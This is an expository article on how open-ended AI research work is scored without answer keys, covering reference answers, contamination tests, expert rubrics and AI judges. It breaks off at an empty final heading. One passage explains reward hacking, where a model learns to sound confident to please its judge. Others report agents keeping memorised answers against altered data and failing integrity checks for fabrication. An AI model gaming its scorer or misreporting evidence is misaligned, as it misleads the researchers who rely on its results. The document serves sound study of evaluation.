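# Scoring insight and original solutions in open-ended AI tasks that have no fixed right answer

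## What a score has to do when there is no answer key

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The rule is usually to compare each response with a *reference answer* that the benchmark's makers fixed in advance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 13.0% used human ratings.

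Exact matching against an answer key works well for arithmetic and multiple-choice exams but poorly for scientific research and engineering design, where many answers are acceptable and the best one may not have been found yet. To score such work, examiners have to replace the answer key with a list of criteria, a panel of experts, a second AI model acting as judge, or a simulated world whose rules only the examiner knows.

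### From a sum to a research question

The sum 417 + 268 has one answer, 685, and anyone can check a response against it.

One packing problem is to fit several hundred rectangles into as few equal-sized bins as possible. A computer can confirm that no rectangles overlap and count the bins, so it can rank any two packings. But with that many rectangles, the smallest possible number of bins may be unknown, and a record packing might come from a method nobody has tried.

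A research question leaves more open. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 scientific problems, includes one from fusion physics. Different models of how heat and particles move through a plasma predict different power outputs for the same reactor under the same operating conditions, and the task is to find out why. The AI system gets a simulator, up to 1,000 iterations and four hours, and it has to choose the experiments itself.

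The packing problem and the fusion problem are both *open-ended tasks*, meaning tasks with many acceptable results and no complete list of them. The fusion problem is also an *exploratory task*, because the agent must decide what to investigate as well as how to answer. (An *agent* is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as code, search and simulators.) *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides tasks into solved, improvable and exploratory problems, and calls a problem exploratory only if it has no known workable solution, as with an unproved conjecture. The benchmark contains 18 improvable problems. It excludes exploratory problems because they lack human baselines or any reliable way to validate a result.

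The distinction predates language models. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed features of a well structured problem, beginning with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. Finding a proof in formal logic has that feature because a program can check the proof, while designing a house lacks such a test, at least at the start. Simon denied that there is a sharp boundary between well structured and ill structured problems. In his view, most problems in the world are ill structured until someone prepares them for a solver.

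Benchmark makers do that preparation, and Simon used chess to illustrate its drawback. The best move exists in principle, but no practical program can compute it, so the program maximises an approximate evaluation of the board instead. The move with the highest evaluation may still not win the game. The evaluation is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one cares about. Nearly every score for open-ended work is also a proxy.

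### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answer used to judge whether a system's output is right or wrong. Researchers use the phrase "no ground truth" for three quite different situations.

Sometimes "open-ended" means that a task has several correct answers. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses the term for web-search tasks that have many valid solutions but require the agent to return only three or five. Each returned item is still right or wrong, so a judge can check them one by one.

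Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet. In the packing problem, a scorer can still compare a new packing with the best one on record. A new scientific hypothesis is harder to score. CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that indexes the chemical literature, points out that a hypothesis with a known answer would not be novel, so a scorer cannot use known answers to test whether a system can produce novel hypotheses. The scorer has to examine the evidence for the hypothesis or wait for someone to test it.

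Competent people sometimes disagree about quality in ways that more information won't settle. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts rated conversational replies and was unanimous on only about half of them. The experts differed over tone, the user's emotional state, and whether a reply should offer advice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of merging such ratings into one "gold label" per item and then choosing the AI judge that agrees with the labels most often. In a test with five commercial models rating the toxicity of text, this practice picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable rating.

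It helps to know which meaning applies, because the remedies differ. More checking helps when a task has several correct answers, but it doesn't resolve principled disagreement. A research task can involve all three meanings. Different explanations may each account for part of what the agent observed, no one has the full explanation, and specialists may disagree about which partial explanation is most valuable.

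### Valid, new, useful, illuminating

A score for open-ended work could measure any of several properties. *Validity* is whether a result is correct, feasible and supported by the evidence offered for it. *Novelty* is how far the result differs from what was already known, so it can only be judged against a stated body of work. *Usefulness* is the result's value for some purpose. *Insight*, as a property of research, is an explanation that lets people understand or predict cases beyond the one it came from. Psychologists also use the word for the sudden "aha!" of solving a problem, as Benedek (2026) explains in *Creativity*, but routine work such as curve-fitting can produce insight in the research sense without such a moment.

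In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) argues for multiplying novelty, usefulness and surprise rather than adding them. A wheel invented today would be very useful but not new, while an airplane built out of cinderblocks would be new but unable to fly. Suppose each property runs from 0 to 1. Adding novelty and usefulness gives both inventions a total of 1, the same as a modest improvement that scores 0.5 on each. Multiplying them gives the wheel and the airplane 0 and the modest improvement 0.25. Later work on rewarding AI systems for novelty involves the same choice.

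Two results can be equally valid, and even make identical predictions, yet differ in insight. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. Lorentz and FitzGerald explained the failure by supposing that moving objects contract. Einstein's special relativity also explained it, and Simonton notes that the equations are strictly equivalent. A test of predictions alone would therefore give both explanations the same score. But Lorentz and FitzGerald had patched classical physics after the fact, while Einstein dropped some of its central premises.

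Measurements of AI agents show something similar. Geng and colleagues scored the mechanisms that agents proposed on how well they predicted held-out data and on how many expert-written insight questions they could answer. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra scored 47.4% on prediction, against 48.8% for the existing human solutions, but 29.4% on insight, against 69.7%. The insight gap may be overstated, because the questions draw partly on what human scientists had already found, and an agent gets no credit for discoveries the questions don't cover. Still, the prediction scores alone would have made the agent look nearly level with the scientists.

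### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has a task, a piece of submitted work, a judge or automatic checker, and a rule for combining verdicts into a score. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on 15 open research problems, specifies all four. The agent receives a published paper with its code and data, plus a task description. It submits a follow-up paper, new code and the logs of its runs. The judge applies two *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that a submission meets or fails. One rubric concerns the research direction and the other concerns the integrity of the work. The criteria cover the quantities, procedures and likely failures relevant to that direction, so the judge can work without a reference solution.

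A judge can assess only what the task requires the agent to submit. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) separates benchmarks that grade outcomes from benchmarks that grade decisions along the way, such as which experiments an agent ran and whether it trusted a faulty tool. A judge who sees only a final number cannot tell a careful experiment from a lucky guess. With the agent's logs, the judge can see the difference but has much more to read.

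The combining rule looks like bookkeeping, but it can change who wins. In *EurekaBench* a proposed mechanism must first pass every test of basic scientific common sense. If it does, its score is

$$\frac{\text{prediction points} + \text{insight points}}{\text{number of prediction criteria} + \text{number of insight questions}}$$

and if it fails even one test, its score is zero. Take a mechanism that earns 1.8 points on three prediction criteria and answers three of nine insight questions. It scores 4.8/12, or 40%, and a single failed test would reduce that to nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT 6 Astra on insight, 36.2% to 29.4%, yet Astra came out ahead on the combined score, 28.7% to 27.3%. Astra predicted better, and it failed the common-sense tests on 10 problems where Opus 5 failed on 15. Someone who thinks a flawed mechanism can still teach us something might reasonably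 prefer another rule.

### Reliability and construct validity

A score is *reliable* if the same work gets the same score when the same judge assesses it again or a different judge does. AI judges are unreliable in both ways. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models rate the same response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains agents to research questions and write reports, compared two AI judges' rankings of the same three responses to each of 45 tasks. The rankings were identical on 28 tasks.

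Unreliable scores make small differences hard to detect. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gave four coding agents total scores between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, but statistical analysis could not reliably distinguish any two of them. A ranking by total score would still have shown a winner. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

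A perfectly reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Every judge would get the same word count for a research paper, but the count is almost no guide to the quality of the research. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is supposed to measure. It is a property of the score, whereas validity as defined earlier is a property of the result. Bean and colleagues trace the steps from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and finally a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. A weakness at any step undermines the claim. In the review, 53.4% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity.

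Such evidence can come from correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws on the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 asked that tests of the same ability agree with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A novelty score should agree with the judgments of specialists who know the earlier work, and correlate little with length or polish.

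Another way to check a test is to try to score well on it without the ability it is meant to measure. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) worries that scores for scientific discovery may reflect recall, unstated scoring rules or shortcuts. Lorup includes a difficulty level in the benchmark only if a scripted ideal solver succeeds on at least 75% of 64 trial problems and the strongest plausible strategy that uses no deduction succeeds on at most 25%. This rules out only the shortcuts that someone thought to try, so others could still succeed.

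### Two older approaches from creativity research

Psychologists have been scoring answers without a key since at least the 1950s. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which Ellis Paul Torrance developed for schoolchildren, include tasks such as listing unusual uses for a tin can. The original scoring measures the number of relevant ideas (fluency), the number of categories they fall into (flexibility), their statistical rarity (originality) and their level of detail (elaboration). These are mostly counts, which makes them easy to repeat, but rarity depends on the comparison group. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* (Kershaw, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2019) notes that an idea is more likely to look rare in a small sample.

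The Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, uses no explicit criteria. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, describes agreement among people who know the field as the basis for the assessment, even if they cannot say why a work is creative. The judges work independently, rate the works in random order and relative to each other, and receive no training or definition of creativity. Kershaw and colleagues report that Amabile used 6 to 15 judges per study, and that more judges raise the measured agreement. But in *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges of haiku agreed so poorly, with a reliability below 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect, that the researchers discarded the ratings. In *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*, four raters of unusual uses for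 objects reached 0.93, but they were judging very short answers and, contrary to Amabile's rules, had instructions about what counts as creative. A research paper is closer to a haiku than to these short answers in how much a judge has to take in at once.

### What people do with the scores

The most familiar use of a score is to compare the work of two systems. Another is to judge how far AI can automate research, which matters to companies, governments and scientists planning their careers. For the second use, the choice of task matters as much as the score. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes predictive tools, for which people supply the problem, the data and the measure of success, from an "AI Scientist" that forms hypotheses, designs experiments and revises its beliefs. An excellent result on a packing problem is evidence about the predictive kind of work,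 but it is little evidence of whether the same system could have picked the problem.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score serves as a reward, and errors in it have different effects than in the first two uses.

Suppose a judge adds five points to any answer that states its conclusion confidently, whether or not the evidence supports it. If two systems write equally confidently, the bonus doesn't affect how they compare, and random errors shrink when averaged over enough tasks. But in training, confident attempts always beat less confident ones of equal quality, so the model learns to sound confident, and its scores rise by up to five points with no improvement in the work. This is a simple case of *reward hacking*,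 raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. A judge can also be too generous. In preliminary tests for *QUEST*, roughly half of the responses scored close to 1 when the researchers removed the reference report that anchored the judge's scale. A reward like that does little to favor the model's better attempts.

*EurekaBench* includes a small, relevant experiment, although it involved no training. Geng and colleagues showed Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions before it began work on two of the problems. The contribution of insight to its score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. Some of that gain may reflect better insight, since a good question helps a scientist decide where to look. But the benchmark was partly meant to test whether the model could decide that for itself. A model in training also learns what its judge rewards, even if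 nobody shows it the questions.

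## Why reference answers reward reproducing known work

To score responses against a reference answer, a benchmark maker needs the answer before the test begins. The easiest way to get one is to choose a question that somebody has already settled, usually in a published paper. The maker uses the paper's conclusion as the reference, withholds the paper from the AI system, and gives higher scores to responses closer to that conclusion, so a system earns a perfect score by reproducing a known result.

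When answers are graded against a reference, a valid answer that differs from it counts as wrong, and a finding that goes beyond it gets no credit. A system that remembers the reference answer also scores as well as one that worked it out.

### From a published paper to an exam question

In *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) built such a test for single-cell biology, the study of gene activity in individual cells. They started with 22 papers from 2024 and 2025, all with open data and code. One language model drew ten candidate findings from each paper, and another wrote code to reproduce them. Human reviewers ran the code and kept a finding only if the output matched what the paper reported. The team turned the remaining 41 findings, from 13 papers, into 50 open-ended questions with reference answers and 50 multiple-choice questions. One open-ended question asks how the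 proportions of cell states change after chemotherapy in patients with high-risk neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue.

The reviewers' check makes the references more trustworthy, but it also limits the benchmark to what the original scientists noticed and chose to report. Panigrahi and colleagues worded the open-ended questions loosely so that an agent could reach the correct answer in several ways, but the correct answer is still the published finding.

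### Replacing people and replacing investigation

People who worry that such tests encourage "substitution" may mean either of two things. An AI system can substitute for people by doing work they already know how to do. It can also substitute recall and search for investigation, and so give the right answer without having studied the evidence.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, are concerned with the replacement of people. They argue that testing AI systems alone steers developers toward automation, and they propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, writes the team's performance as

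$$Y = f(K, L)$$

where $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ is the number of minutes of human time. A conventional benchmark measures only $f(K, 0)$, the system on its own. Suppose that two systems score 70 and 75 alone, and that a person scores 85 when working with the first but only 78 with the second, because its output is harder to check. The conventional benchmark would favor the second system, while a centaur evaluation would favor the first.

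Tests with human participants cost more and are harder to repeat, according to the project page. *CentaurBench* avoids the expense by having each model write advice for a weaker language model, which then does the task. This measures a kind of assistance, but not whether a person would understand or trust the advice.

Either kind of substitution can occur without the other. An agent may investigate a dataset carefully and still replace the scientist who used to do that work. A model may also be a great help to a scientist by recalling an obscure paper, without investigating anything. Centaur evaluations address the effect on people, but they don't show whether an answer came from evidence or memory.

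### Scoring three invented answers

*HeurekaBench* uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the judge. The judge splits the response and the reference into "atomic facts", the smallest claims that can be checked separately, and labels each reference fact as present, partial, missing or incorrect in the response. To count as present, a fact needs support from the dataset, such as a percentage or the label of a cell cluster. The judge then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. A response gets 5 if every reference fact is present and nothing contradicts the reference, and 1 if every reference fact is missing. Responses that contain some or most of the facts get 3 or 4.

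A hypothetical task pairs a dataset of muscle cells from young and old donors with the question "What changes with age?" The reference answer states that stem cells become rarer and that inflammatory signals rise in the muscle fibers. The three responses below are all correct and cite figures from the data.

| Invented response | Reference facts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cells become rarer and inflammatory signals rise | Both present | 5 |
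| The same, plus a new finding that support cells multiply around the nerve endings | Both present | 5 |
| Only the finding about support cells | Both missing | 1 |

The instructions tell the judge to ignore additional information that doesn't contradict the reference, so the second response's new finding neither raises nor lowers its score. An agent trained on this score would have no reason to report the nerve finding and a good reason to guess what the paper's research was meant to find.

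The question asked what changes with age, and the third response correctly describes such a change, yet it gets the same score as a response that says it cannot answer. That score would be fair if the question had been about stem cells, because the response would then be off the subject. The third response also scores lower than a vague guess, even though the instructions penalize apparent recall. If a model wrote, without opening the data, that stem cells "probably" decline and inflammation "likely" increases, the judge should label both facts partial and give a 2.

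Panigrahi and colleagues checked the GPT-4o judge against 11 human experts on 25 responses and found a rank correlation of 0.93 with the experts' most common score. But the experts also graded relative to the reference, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the answer key much as a person would, but is little evidence about whether the key rewards the right things. The best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 2.58 out of 5. That average alone doesn't show how many of the low scores went to bad analyses and how many to correct findings missing from the papers.

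Sometimes the reference answer is flawed. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, examined BAISBench, another single-cell benchmark built from published studies. They found 22 multiple-choice questions that a single statistic from the supplied data could settle. For four of these, the data did not support the official answer. In one case, the gene in the answer key was missing from the files, and in another, a different gene marked the cell type more strongly. An agent that remembered the paper would get credit on such questions even though one that analyzed the data correctly could lose it.

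A single reference makes even less sense for longer work. The blog post *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* gives the example of literature reviews, which people write quite differently from the same sources, so a difference from the original review is not evidence of a mistake.

### Contamination and recall

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data or in sources it can search. King objects that finding an answer that was already in the training data is not discovery. To guard against contamination, Panigrahi and colleagues used papers from 2024 and 2025. They also had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt every question, then dropped the open-ended ones on which both scored above 3. This removes what those two models had already learned, but newer models may have been trained on the papers, so the protection weakens with time.

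Zhang and Li tested for recall more directly by changing the data. One BAISBench question asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The official answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left", and received full credit under the benchmark's scoring rule. Zhang and Li then swapped the values for PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7. In 11 of 16 runs, the agents still answered PECAM1 and received full credit, while the five runs that followed the data received none.

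Zhang and Li repeated this on 18 questions. Three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li also calculated an "evidence-grounded accuracy", which counts a correct answer only if the agent passes two further tests. When the evidence disappears, the agent must change its answer or say that the data are insufficient. When the evidence reverses, it must follow the new evidence. On this measure the models averaged 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy, 87%, but the highest grounded accuracy, 56%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% and 31%. The full comparison included only six agents, so this reversal in ranking could be due to chance, and every agent scored between 17% and 28% on a stricter version of the measure.

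The agents were mostly able to read the data. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. When the evidence was reversed, the agents followed it in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. Knowing the names had apparently led them to rely on memory over the data.

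These results don't prove that the benchmark's answers had leaked. A biologist would also know PECAM1 as a marker of endothelial cells, and might reasonably suspect an error in data that suggested otherwise. But in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. And when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, agents followed them in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the 61% overall. Whether the models had memorized the studies or just knew the biology, their high scores were weak evidence that they could learn something from a new dataset.

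Even a judge who reads an agent's work on the original data can't tell whether it would follow the data if they changed, because two agents could leave identical records and then behave differently on the altered data. Zhang and Li also gave language models the official answer and had them grade the runs on reversed data. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, a run that followed the data outscored one that ignored them only about 12% of the time. Telling the judge that matching the reference was not enough raised the figure to 83%. Testing agents on reversed data is laborious, though, because someone has to alter each dataset by hand and verify what it now supports.

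### Predicting what a paper concluded

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) uses agreement with published conclusions as a measure of discovery. It draws on 45 recent papers from searches for bioactive, mechanical and nanoscale materials. A model receives a topic of fewer than five words and a research question of fewer than ten, and predicts the main result in one sentence. A second condition adds the null hypothesis (the assumption that the treatment has no effect), and a third also adds the experimental procedure.

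GPT-5 splits the published result and the prediction into claims. It scores each comparison as 1 if the claims agree, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they conflict. The final score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{RE}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $TP$ is the sum of the positive scores, $FP$ is the absolute value of the sum of the negative scores, and $RE$ is the number of relevant claims. If a paper makes three claims and the model gets two right and one backwards, then $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 2/3. A predicted claim unrelated to anything in the paper adds zero to $TP$, $FP$ and $RE$, so a new finding doesn't change the score, as in *HeurekaBench*.

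GPT-5.4 averaged 0.70 when given only the topic and question, 0.81 when also given the null hypothesis, and 0.80 when the procedure was added. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 0.53 with only the topic and question. GPT-5.4 can therefore often predict the direction of a published result from very little context, which could help a laboratory choose which experiments to run.

The 0.70 score is harder to judge because Lew and colleagues report no score for a guesser or a human specialist. Someone who named the right variables and guessed the direction of each effect at random would score near 0.5. Always guessing that the new treatment worked might score higher, since researchers are more likely to publish successes.

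A score of 0.70 doesn't show that GPT-5.4 discovered anything either, since the model runs no experiment and offers no evidence. High scores are also easiest to get on papers with unsurprising results. In one paper, researchers treated plant fibers with a natural potash salt and found that the resulting composite was stiffer than one made with the usual sodium hydroxide. Gemini 2.5 Pro had predicted that sodium hydroxide would do more for mechanical strength, and scored 0. Lew and colleagues interpret this as reliance on historical knowledge rather than innovation. But the same prediction could have scored well if the experiment had gone the other way, even though the model would have been no more innovative.

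The papers date from March 2026 and the models worked offline, so they probably hadn't memorized the papers themselves. But the set includes reviews, such as one on metal-oxide gas sensors, whose conclusions draw on older work that may well be in the models' training data. The search for "mechanical materials" also returned a study of when to perform tracheostomies on patients receiving mechanical ventilation. GPT-5.4 did best on the bioactive papers, scoring 0.84 when given only the topic and question, but 0.77 when also given the experimental procedure. The drop is odd for a test of reasoning from experiments, though with 15 papers in the group it may be noise. GPT-5 both wrote the reference claims and judged the predictions, which Lew and colleagues acknowledge could favor GPT models.

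### Papers, leaderboards and worked solutions

Benchmarks differ in their *anchor*, the outside standard that gives a score meaning. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses published results. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its findings. The benchmark's makers worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small tasks, which a language model grades. The best agent at the time scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. A more recent entry on LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, a score-tracking page, gives 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *PaperBench* is explicitly a test of replication, so using answers that are already public is not a flaw in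 itself.

OpenAI's MLE-bench scores agents against human leaderboards. It takes 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models, and checks whether an agent's result would have earned a medal. The agent can use any method and can beat the best human entry, which removes much of the penalty for originality. But a leaderboard needs a dataset and a numerical target that somebody has already chosen. Past competitors have also often published their solutions, so contamination is still a risk.

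A third kind of anchor is a worked solution that an expert writes for the test. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to write new research problems that would each take at least three to five hours. Every problem comes with a full solution and a 10-point rubric, and a response needs 7 points to count as a success. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, succeeded on 25% of the research problems and 77% of a separate set of olympiad-style questions with short answers. The scientists agreed not to publish their problems elsewhere. The researchers released 60 of the more than 200 problems and kept the rest private, so that an unusually high score on the public set would suggest contamination.

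A model is less likely to recall a specific answer to a new problem, but the problem's writer still has to know how to solve it. One chemistry problem asks how to modify phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dye molecules, and explain the synthetic method. The rubric gives a point for describing one particular process that uses thiolates, a class of sulfur compounds. A response that proposed a different workable process would presumably lose that point. Wang and colleagues say that the constrained questions test reasoning more than the ability to come up with research ideas.

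Some simulated environments anchor the score to a historical discovery that the designers withhold from the agent.

### The case for reference answers

Reference answers make large tests practical. Wang and colleagues averaged 30 trials for each model on the research problems, which would be a lot of work for a panel of scientists to grade. The scores can also be fairly repeatable. When Panigrahi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with judges from Anthropic and Google, all three judges ranked the top three models in the same order. A published result is also hard to dispute, because the developer of the AI system didn't choose it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes benchmarks that check agents against published claims as having the strongest verification signal in the field, but there is no comparable standard for novelty.

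Reproducing results is also a scientific skill. Panigrahi and colleagues started with about 220 candidate findings and could validate only 41, often because the available data were incomplete or differed from what the analysis needed. An agent that could sort out such problems would be useful even if it never had an original idea. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained on replication tasks that outperformed leading coding agents, including on tasks unlike those in its training. The same paper notes that raising a score on a fixed benchmark can require a new and valuable insight, as with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that search for better programs. Those systems could improve on the best known result because their scores were not limited by how well they matched a published answer.

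Benchmark makers can also drop the reference, as in *Into the Unknown*, or keep it but give it less weight. In *TruthInsightBench*, matching the source study's hidden findings adds at most 10 points to a score out of 100, while 80 points depend on the quality of the agent's own evidence.

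## Rubrics written by experts in place of an answer key

An expert can know what a convincing study of a question would involve without knowing the answer. A study of how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless, for example, should vary the noise, repeat each run and report where the output fails. A rubric breaks that kind of knowledge into criteria that a judge can check one at a time.

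### Writing criteria that a judge can check

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. The benchmark has 101 requests, one of which asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. Three people worked on each rubric. The first drafted the request and its criteria, the second sent them back for revision until they were good enough, and the third made the final changes. The contributors all had technical backgrounds and experience in designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists. They wrote 2,593 criteria in more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request.

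In one example, the first draft of a criterion asks whether the response talked about "different stuff like politics". The final version asks whether it identifies at least five areas of society, such as mental health and the economy. Two judges are much more likely to agree when they apply the final version. The number five is arbitrary, though, and a response that examined only three areas, but in depth, would fail the criterion.

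Sharma and colleagues tested whether such examples help by measuring agreement between AI judges and human graders with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Adding examples to the criteria raised agreement from 0.70–0.73 to 0.72–0.76. When a language model expanded the wording of the criteria, agreement fell to 0.51–0.56, probably because the new wording changed their meaning.

### Adding up the verdicts

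Each criterion in *ResearchRubrics* has a weight between −5 and +5. Positive weights reward something the response should do, and negative weights penalize a mistake. For criterion $i$ with weight $w_i$, the judge gives a verdict $m_i$ of 1 (satisfied), 0.5 (partially satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied). The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Suppose the rubric for the social media question had only three criteria: +5 for covering five areas of society, +3 for discussing regulation, and −4 for sweeping claims about mental health without citations. A response covers the five areas, ignores regulation, and makes some uncited claims, so the judge marks the last criterion as partially satisfied. The score is (5 + 0 − 2)/8, or 37.5%.

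Sharma and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme that counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The same response then scores 5/8 (62.5%), because a partial mistake no longer loses points. Across the whole benchmark, though, scores fell, because the agents lost more in partial credit than they avoided in partial penalties. Google's Gemini Deep Research, the best of the three 2025 systems tested, dropped from 67.7% to 61.5%. AI judges agreed with people much better under the simpler scheme (0.72 to 0.76) than with three verdicts (0.53 to 0.57). Sharma and colleagues blame the lower agreement on the ambiguity of partial credit, although any two graders will agree more often when they have fewer verdicts to choose from.

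The benchmark labels criteria with weights of ±4 or ±5 as mandatory, but a response that fails one loses only those points and can make them up on other criteria. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a report scoring 60% could have a dangerous gap or could be sound but lack polish.

The alternative is to require every criterion. This makes sense if each one is truly necessary, since good writing doesn't compensate for an invented experiment. But the rule is harsher than it looks. Suppose a rubric has 50 independent criteria and an agent passes each one 98% of the time. The agent meets 98% of the criteria on average, but its chance of meeting all of them is

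$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If an agent passes each of 50 criteria 90% of the time, its chance of passing all of them is about 0.5%. At 85%, the chance is about 3 in 10,000. If only 45 of the 50 are required, an agent that passes each criterion 98% of the time would almost always pass, and the 85% agent would pass about 22% of the time. These figures assume that the criteria are independent. In practice, failures tend to cluster, because an agent that skips an experiment fails every criterion about that experiment, so full passes are more common than the figures suggest.

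A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a flawless paper on each of 50 criteria, the paper passes all of them only 36% of the time. The examiner could collect four verdicts on each criterion and require at least three passes, which would raise the figure to about 89%. But this works only for random errors, because a judge that misunderstands a criterion will probably misunderstand it all four times.

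### Fifteen directions that nobody had pursued

*Into the Unknown* requires a response to meet every criterion. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past positions at US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, each of which they judged would merit publication if done well. Some involve improving on an existing method, such as by developing an algorithm that reconstructs functions faster than two named competitors. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate, or where a theory of laser beams in plasma stops matching detailed simulations.

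The scientists described each direction in a few sentences and listed what a successful paper would have to do. Claude Opus 5 expanded these notes into a full task description and two rubrics, which the scientists then edited line by line. They made 112 edits, or seven to eight per task. Sharma and colleagues had people write rubrics from scratch, because a model's draft may anchor reviewers who start from it. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* supplied their requirements before Claude wrote anything, which reduces that risk, but many of the rubric questions are still Claude's interpretation of what they wanted.

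The task description told the agents every condition they had to meet. They had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

A submission must satisfy three conditions. *Integrity* means that the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims. *Completeness* means that the agent supplied everything the task required, including code and records. *Sufficiency* means that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. The integrity rubric covers the first condition, and the direction rubric covers the other two. For each condition $k$, the judge's verdicts give a pass rate

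$$p_k = \frac{\text{items passed for condition } k}{\text{items that belong to condition } k}$$

and a submission is valid only if $p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1$. A second, "almost" grading accepts 90% on a condition.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions was valid.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Papers that passed every integrity item (of 15) |
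|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It passed the integrity check, but neither it nor any other submission met the scientist's conditions for success.

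The agents that scored zero still differed widely. GPT-6 Astra passed almost twice as many direction items as GLM-5.3. Under the 90% threshold, GPT-6 Astra met the sufficiency condition on four papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each, and Claude Fable 5 on two. Because small failures add up quickly, an agent that passes 84% of the items would be expected to get a strict score of zero. Each agent also made only 15 attempts. If the problems are a fair sample of such work, zero successes in 15 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%.

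### What went wrong

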